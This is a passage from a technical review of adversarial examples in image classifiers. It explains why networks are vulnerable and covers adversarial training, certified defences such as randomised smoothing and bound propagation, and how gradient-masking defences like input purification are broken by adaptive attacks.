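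Shafahi and colleagues also show that the number of dimensions alone does not determine how easy images are to attack. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels, the L2 budget needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of $b$. The L2 size of the image grows by the same factor, so the enlarged digits are no easier to attack in relative terms. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many inputs as CIFAR-10 photographs (3,136 and 3,072), yet the photographs proved far easier to attack, even when the classifiers were trained on adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes them less concentrated. They call the question in their title, whether adversarial examples are inevitable, "ill-posed" because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the norm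 and the budget.

Nobody knows the true density of natural images, so nobody can use the theorems to work out how robust a classifier of photographs could be. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the geometric argument to targeted attacks and tests its assumptions by experiment. Key assumptions failed, which suggests that geometry alone may not explain the vulnerability. People are a further counterexample because, as *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out, they seem to classify robustly with few errors. That paper proposes limits on computation as another possible cause, in which case a robust classifier could exist but be too hard to find.

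### Inputs unlike the training data

Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible images, and researchers often picture them as a thin curved sheet, or manifold, in the space of pixel values. Training constrains the network's behaviour on the sheet but does little to constrain it nearby. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training digit, the weights attached to it may keep their random starting values. An attacker who brightens that pixel then gets an essentially arbitrary response. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* recounts a related proposal from 2016, in which Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued that the boundary between two classes can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies close to the data.

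Networks can make confident errors on inputs unlike their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure noise to a maxout network trained on digits. The network gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. When it computed each digit's probability independently, as in a multi-label classifier, the share fell to 68%. An RBF network made no such errors.

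*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this overconfidence is built into ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gap between the highest logit and the others then grows linearly with α. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, for example, the confidence is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The confidence approaches 100% for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the final region.

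Pixel values cannot grow without limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then moved the pixels back into the permitted range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

These results concern inputs far from the data, whereas an adversarial example is by definition close to a real image. They show that a network's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, but do not explain why changing each pixel by 1/255 is enough to produce such an input. In 2019, David Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the data manifold, so leaving the manifold cannot be the whole explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes an explanation for adversarial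 examples both on and off the manifold. It attributes them to the high dimensionality of the "machine perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that a network assigns to a given class, and argues that eliminating them might require lowering that dimensionality.

### Features that share directions

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause inside the network. A network represents many features, such as "furry" or "has wheels", as directions in the space of a layer's activations. It often has more features than the layer has dimensions, so the directions must overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. ResNet-18, for instance, reads 1,000 class logits from a layer of only 512 numbers. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, of length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

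$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j),$$

where $h$ is the layer's activity and the sum is interference from other features. A natural image activates few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate many. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, activating all of them at a strength of 0.2 adds 1.0 to the reading for "cat", as much as the "cat" feature itself at full strength. This is the linearity argument again, applied to hidden layers, and it gives a reason why unrelated patterns affect a class at all.

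Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to represent 100 features with 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them and become more vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a more than threefold rise in vulnerability in such models. Training on adversarial examples reduced the number of features per dimension.

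Gorton and Lewis could only measure superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for networks trained on adversarial examples, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network and test whether robustness changed, so they cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

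Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the perturbation itself. They trained small linear networks to classify inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. If $W_e$ maps the input to that layer and $w_j$ is the direction from which the network reads class $j$, the L2 perturbation that does most to raise class $k$ over class $j$ satisfies

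$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted perturbations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The success rate of transfer attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features became more alike. Image classifiers with a similar narrow layer also showed the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

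The close match between PGD and the formula is limited evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula gives the steepest direction in any linear network of this form, so PGD should roughly follow it whether or not the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cautions that an attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source. The transfer result is more informative because it depends on how the features are arranged.

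### What this means for detection

Networks often classify adversarial examples with very high confidence, so low confidence is not a reliable warning sign. Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was 94.9% confident on average on real test images and almost 100% confident on adversarial examples with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Given one image of each kind, the network was more confident about the real one only about 3% of the time. Training networks to be unsure about noise images and everything near them raised this figure to 51% on CIFAR-10, which is about chance level, and to 78% on photographs of house numbers, with almost no change in accuracy on clean images.

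If adversarial examples lie off the data distribution, comparing several labels might detect them better, because nothing there forces the outputs for "cat" and "animal" to agree. But far from the data, each output of a multi-label ReLU network will usually be a confident yes or no, and the combination may still happen to satisfy the rules. Adversarial examples on the data manifold are even more likely to produce consistent labels.

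Non-robust features are a bigger problem for such a check. If the perturbation that turns a motorbike into a "cat" contains patterns found in real pictures of cats, it should also raise the score for "animal", since every cat in the training data is an animal. But the motorbike is still visible, so the score for "vehicle" may stay high and break the rule that a cat is not a vehicle. Ilyas and colleagues worked with single-label classifiers, so their experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

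In the linear example, having to keep labels consistent might weaken an attack. Suppose "cat" and "animal" each have 150,528 weights of size 0.01, with matching signs on half of the inputs. Attacking "cat" alone raises its score by 5.9 and leaves "animal" unchanged, which may well produce a contradiction. Changing only the inputs where the signs match raises both scores by about 2.95 with the same ε. If the signs matched on more inputs, the "cat" score would fall less far short of 5.9.

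Under superposition, the labels that change together depend on which features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data affect which features overlap. The scores of labels that usually occur together may therefore rise together, while accidental overlaps would raise the scores of unrelated labels and cause contradictions. The attack may also leave traces inside the network. In the last stage of ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active features for clean images, 351 under PGD and 128 under FGSM. A detector based on this count would therefore miss FGSM, the weaker attack. They did not test an attack designed to keep the count low.

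The geometric theorems assume that the classifier gives every input a label. They don't apply to a classifier that can reject inputs, because it may assign labels in only a small part of the space. But as Shafahi and colleagues point out, an attacker could still easily push images into the region that the classifier rejects. Rejection can therefore prevent a wrong label without guaranteeing that the user gets the right one.

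## Training for robustness and proving it

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes it as the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences. Researchers measure its success by attacking the trained network, which gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Certification gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the label.

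### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attacker finds. For each batch of images, the training program does the following:

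1. It runs PGD against the network's current weights, often for ten steps from a random starting point.
2. It computes the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
3. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss and discards the perturbations.

The program has to repeat the attack every time, because a perturbation computed against old weights may not work on new ones.

The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights can also change which perturbation does the most harm. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found the true maximum. Under those conditions, a step that reduces the loss for that perturbation also reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly, since ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD may miss the maximum.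 Even so, the worst-case loss, as measured by PGD, fell consistently in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

A linear classifier shows what this does to the weights. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the score is $w \cdot x$, the worst perturbation within an L-infinity budget leaves a margin of

$$y\,(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

so every unit of weight costs ε. In the earlier example of a faint texture that shifts pixels by 0.01, a weight of 1 on such a pixel adds 0.01 to the average margin but costs 0.02 when ε = 0.02, so adversarial training pushes it towards zero. A pixel that differs by 0.1 between the classes would keep its weight. The classifier loses evidence that was useful on clean images, which is one reason why clean accuracy falls.

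### Cheaper training and how it fails

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training against FGSM, which takes a single step, reduces the computation but can produce a network that resists only that single-step attack. The network's output curves so that a full-length step overshoots, as in the two-pixel example, while an attack with shorter steps still succeeds. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

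*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in percent for networks trained and tested with an L-infinity budget of 12/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.23 | 0.00 |
| FGSM from a random start | 61.65 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with added noise | 62.56 | 30.17 |
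| The paper's own method | 71.12 | 32.13 |

The network with the highest clean accuracy had no robustness, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the failure. Plain FGSM training worked well at a smaller budget of 2/255, with a robust accuracy of 74.72%.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast training method that collapsed in about half of its runs. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed, and their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.45% at 8/255. Four runs are too few to rule out an occasional failure. Only one method in the comparison did better, and it used several attack steps and several times as much computation.

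### The cost in clean accuracy

Plain adversarial training has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds one. It starts from the fact that robust error is the sum of two parts. Clean error is the share of inputs that the network already gets wrong, and boundary error is the share that it gets right until an attacker pushes them over the boundary. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

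$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x + \delta)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one, and is 0 when they are identical. This term does not use the correct label, so it rewards stable predictions whether or not they are correct.

Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat lowers one network's probability for "cat" from 90% to 60%, and a second network's from 80% to 70%. With two classes, the first network has a clean loss of 0.105 and a divergence of 0.226, and the second has a clean loss of 0.223 and a divergence of 0.026. At β = 0.5, the first network has the lower total, 0.22 against 0.24. At β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the second has the lower total, 0.35 against 1.24.

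RobustBench lists networks of the same design trained by both methods on CIFAR-10. The network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for the TRADES network. Boundary error (the difference between the two accuracies) is 31.8% with TRADES instead of 43.1%, but clean error is 2.2 percentage points higher. The TRADES budget was slightly smaller, at 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314).

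Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would have been after ordinary training. Bunzel worked this out for the adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The last column of the table gives their average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Difference |
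|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.59 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −17.47 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs instead of ten, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. About half of the comparisons use a figure for a similar design because nobody had published one for the exact design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 difference shrinks to 14 points, based on ten models. On the other hand, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were trained on additional data, so the comparison may understate how much accuracy robustness takes away from them.

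Robust models now lose less accuracy on clean images than they used to. Their mean clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, although the best ordinary classifier reached 91%. Theorists disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites one analysis that finds the trade-off inherent and another that claims a better definition of robustness could remove it.

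### The RobustBench standings

Bunzel's survey of July 2026 gives the leading model in each of the four categories. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
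| ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 |

All four come from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. It inserts an operator at the activation functions that suppresses variations in a feature around its mean. Those variations contribute little to clean accuracy, but adversarial perturbations depend on them heavily. The operator might also make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which would make the network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack partly guards against this because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

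The record accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks was 65.87% in October 2020 and has since risen to 75.28%. An undefended network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Bunzel found no models published after 2024 on the leaderboard. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may just have stopped submitting models.

### How far scale can go

Much of the progress came from larger networks and more training images, including images made by generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could continue. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss, the simplest of which is

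$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become. Both $B$ and $E$ are higher when the synthetic images are less realistic.

With good synthetic data, a hundredfold increase in computing is best used to train a network about nine times as large on a dataset about eleven times as large. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too big for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Increasing the computing to more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations raised it to 73.71%.

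The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. More computing alone is not a practical way to reach human performance. Even with unlimited realistic data, doing so would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the images themselves caused the plateau. AutoAttack had defeated their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four got it right, or if one person did with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the perturbation had added something that looked like that class.

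If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. This only weakly confirms the prediction, because three researchers are a small sample, the attack targeted the network and not them, and the prediction extends nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. The finding that some images are invalid is more secure, since anyone can look at them. They break the condition that the correct answer should stay the same, and removing them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. A rule-based defence could not be expected to catch them either, because if a picture of a horse now really looks like a frog, the labels "frog" and "animal" are consistent and arguably right.

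*MeanSparse* has since beaten the 73.71% record, but no later work has clearly replaced the scaling laws. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares how models trained on far larger collections of real images handle alterations such as random perturbations and geometric masks. Those models had supervised, self-supervised or contrastive training (which teaches a network to match related items, such as pictures and captions), so the results don't replace Bartoldson and colleagues' predictions for adversarial training.

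### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks under one norm and one perturbation budget, ε. Consider two linear classifiers, one with 100 weights of 0.1 and the other with a single weight of 5. Under the L-infinity norm, an attacker can change a classifier's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 10ε for the first classifier and 5ε for the second. Under the L2 norm, the limit is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is ε for the first and 5ε for the second.

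| Budget | 100 weights of 0.1 | One weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| L2 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The second classifier is twice as robust to the L-infinity attack but five times as vulnerable to the L2 attack. Training against L-infinity perturbations alone could favour it, because an attacker who can change every pixel only slightly gains little against a classifier that depends on a single pixel. An L2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on that pixel.

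On real data, the gains from adversarial training also vary with the attack. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) retrained classifiers that detect intrusions in network traffic, adding "adversarial" as a third label beside "normal" and "attack". The average success rate of attacks fell from 56% to 25%, but the improvement depended on the type of attack and on which adversarial examples were in the training set.

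Some failures involve no small perturbation. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' answers. The four classifiers studied matched an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

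The design of the experiment explains part of this result. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so their average agreement with people had to be about 50%. The experiment does show that none of the four stood out as more human-like than the others. Another 17 robust models provide a fairer test because they had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

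*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measured the number of dimensions in which images vary when a network assigns them to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real pictures of the class. Across 18 networks, the number tended to be lower for those with higher robust accuracy, but even for the most robust it was far higher than for real pictures. The 90% threshold may explain part of this correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on real images that they classify correctly, so the threshold selects more extreme images for them than for ordinary networks.

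### Certifying with random noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a classifier $g$ whose robustness can be guaranteed. Given an image, $g$ makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most frequent label. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can only slightly change how often $f$ returns each label.

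To derive the exact limit, suppose there are two classes, "cat" and "dog", and $f$ labels a noisy copy of $x$ "cat" with probability $p > 1/2$. An attacker moves the image by δ, which has L2 length $r$. The proof uses nothing about $f$ except $p$, so it must allow for the least favourable set of "cat" images with probability $p$.

A noisy image $z$ becomes more or less likely when the centre of the noise moves from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The ratio of its new probability density to its old one is

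$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows as $z$ lies further in the direction of δ. In the worst case, $f$ says "cat" exactly where this ratio is lowest. That region is everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at some distance $t$ from $x$.

Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(u) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $u$, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The near side must have probability $p$, so Φ(t/σ) = p and t = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the attack the centre is closer to the boundary by $r$, and the probability of "cat" is

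$$\Phi\left(\frac{t - r}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above 1/2 as long as $r$ is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, "cat" still gets at least 75% of the vote. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and beyond that the label may change. The formula also holds with more than two classes if p is the probability of the leading class, because the others together have at most 1 − p.

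Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) runs the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepts a 0.1% chance of error. If the network labels 9,000 copies "cat", the safe estimate of $p$ is about 0.890 and the certified radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 agree, the safe estimate is 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ.

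More noise permits a larger radius but hides more of the image. A noise level σ of 0.25 works well for small radii and 1.0 for large ones, but no single value works well for both. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* therefore adds a network that picks σ for each image. The proof requires σ to be the same before and after the attack, so the network's choice must be stable around each image. The method also uses a diffusion model to remove noise from each noisy copy before classifying it.

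Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports it for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to the pixel values. An L1 budget of 1 would let an attacker change one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1. Methods for this norm often use Laplace or uniform noise, with different formulas for the radius. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

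| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise (2019), ordinary training | 10.6 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Laplace noise (2019), training with noise | 55.7 | 33.2 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| Uniform noise (2020), training with noise | 69.8 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 29.2 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing (2026) | 84.3 | 82.0 | 78.4 | 76.1 |

Smoothing works only if the underlying classifier can handle noisy images, and a network trained without noise is close to guessing on them. The figures for the newest method need more care than the others because it treats the network as linear around each image. This saves time by letting the method calculate the effect of the noise instead of sampling it, but real networks are only roughly linear over that range. Unless the method also limits the error of this approximation, its radius is an estimate and not a proof in the same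 sense.

Certified accuracy is usually well below accuracy under attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a smoothed traffic classifier had 91% to 100% accuracy under transfer attacks and 59% to 82% certified accuracy. This gap does not measure how conservative the certificates are, because transfer attacks are weak, the attacks and certificates used different norms, and the accuracy under attack counts only inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

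### Certifying with bounds

Bound propagation works on the network itself, without noise or sampling. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take under attack and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each unit can take. If the lowest possible margin of the true class is positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

Suppose two pixels can each lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and a small network computes

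$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \quad m = h_2 - h_1,$$

where $m$ is the margin. The difference between the pixels lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.2. In the same way, $h_2$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the label is certified.

The true minimum is 0.3. The calculation combined the lowest $h_2$ with the highest $h_1$, but no pair of pixel values produces both. If the margin were smaller by 0.2 everywhere, the method would give a lower limit of −0.1 and fail to certify a safe label. Such slack builds up over many layers, and bounds for a large network with ordinary training are often too loose to be useful. Tighter methods account for how units depend on the same pixels, but they need more computation. Developers can also train a network to keep its bounds tight, which usually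 lowers clean accuracy.

Bound propagation gives a guarantee that is certain, and it suits the L-infinity norm because that budget is a range for each pixel. It can also continue through logical rules placed after the network, as in some work on rule-based correction. Smoothing works for very large networks because it treats the network as a black box, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and covers only the smoothed classifier.

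### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate holds for one norm, and converting it to another can make it almost useless. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε on an image with $n$ values can have an L2 size of up to ε√n, so the L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.64/√n. That is about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, well short of the usual 8/255, and 0.4/255 for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, which is less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Neither an L2 nor an L-infinity certificate of this size would cover the stickers on a stop sign.

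A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable. A classifier can have a large certified radius around an input it misclassifies, and a user has no correct label to check against. Stability can even be a mistake if the radius is large enough to include images a person would put in another class, like the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

In a multi-label classifier, each label needs its own certificate. If "cat" is stable within 0.64 and "animal" only within 0.3, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 may be able to remove "animal" and create a contradiction, which a rule-based check would reject. If "animal" is missing from a picture of a motorbike and stable within 0.64, no attacker with the same budget can make the classifier label the picture as both a cat and an animal. Smoothing would need to certify every label in the rules. With ten labels and a 0.1% chance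 of error for each, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could be as high as 1%.

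## Cleaning, detecting and rejecting inputs without domain knowledge

Unlike adversarial training, many defences leave a network's weights unchanged and add a step before or after the network. Input cleaning, also called purification, alters every image to try to remove any perturbation before the network classifies it. A detector checks inputs for signs of an attack and rejects suspicious ones. Both approaches are attractive because they can protect a network that is already in use, but most such defences that looked strong at first have failed under adaptive attacks.

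### Early cleaning methods

The simplest cleaner blurs the image, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that blurring undid 80% of the MNIST adversarial examples that only just crossed the boundary between classes. But averaging is a weighted sum, which networks already compute, so an attacker can treat the blur as an extra first layer and take the gradient through it. An attack computed this way needed no larger perturbation than an attack on the undefended network.

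Other cleaners are harder to differentiate through. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Two defences from 2018 use generative models, which are networks trained to produce realistic images. PixelDefend searches near the input for the image that is most probable under its model. Defense-GAN replaces the input with a similar image from its generator. Both assume that adversarial examples lie away from natural images, so moving an input back towards natural images should remove the perturbation.

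Rounding shows why such cleaners can look stronger than they are. Suppose a cleaner rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth. It turns both 0.54 and 0.541 into 0.5, so a tiny change in the pixel has no effect on the network's output. The computed gradient is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 would change the rounded value to 0.6, so the adversarial examples may still be there.

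### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when it denies the attacker useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation did this by making the network so confident that its gradients rounded to zero. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks that stayed within the developers' own perturbation budgets defeated six of these completely and one partly.

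For cleaners that break the gradient, such as rounding, the researchers introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the cleaner $g$ normally to get the network's output, but computes the gradient as if the cleaner had left the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } g(x).$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the network's slope at 0.5. If brightening the pixel helps the attack, the attacker raises it from 0.54 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The approximation works because a cleaner's output has to stay close to its input, since large changes would ruin accuracy on clean images. If a step in the defence changes its input more drastically, the attacker can use a smooth function that approximates the step.

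Randomness causes a different problem. One defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random, so a gradient computed for one draw could be useless for the next. The attacker's remedy is to average over many draws $t$, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))].$$

This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The developers of the resizing defence had considered an attack on so many random patterns computationally impossible.

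Generative cleaners run long chains of computation, where gradients tend to shrink towards zero or grow very large. The attacker can skip the chain with BPDA or search directly among the images that the generator can produce. The table gives four of the defences' accuracy under attack, in percent, before and after the new attacks.

| Defence | Dataset | Originally reported | After re-evaluation |
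|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| Strongest input transformations, such as quilting | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. A later attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

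Defense-GAN was the one defence that the attacks only partly broke, with a success rate of 45% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that its generator can produce. A perfect cleaner would leave these images unchanged, but the real one was imprecise and altered many of them, which accounted for some of the defence's robustness. The two defences that did not rely on masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce the robustness claimed for either.

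Several signs suggest that a robustness figure reflects masked gradients. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or an attack without gradients may do better than a white-box attack. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Enlarging the budget may not help the attacker, or an unlimited budget may still leave some images correctly classified. These are anomalies because an attacker with more information or more freedom should never do worse. In Croce and Hein's results, for example, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy more than PGD on the cross-entropy loss for three of the four models shown earlier.

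### Diffusion purification

Cleaning became popular again with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to the input to overwhelm the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model to restore the image. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the content of the image.

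A usable amount of noise still leaves traces of a large perturbation. Suppose someone knows both the clean and the attacked image, which are an L2 distance $r$ apart, and receives a copy of one of them, chosen at random, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Their best guess about which image it came from is right with probability Φ(r/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function used in randomised smoothing. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74. At that distance, the guess is right 96% of the time even with σ = 0.5, which obscures much of a small photograph. The defence therefore depends on the diffusion model not rebuilding a harmful pattern from those traces.

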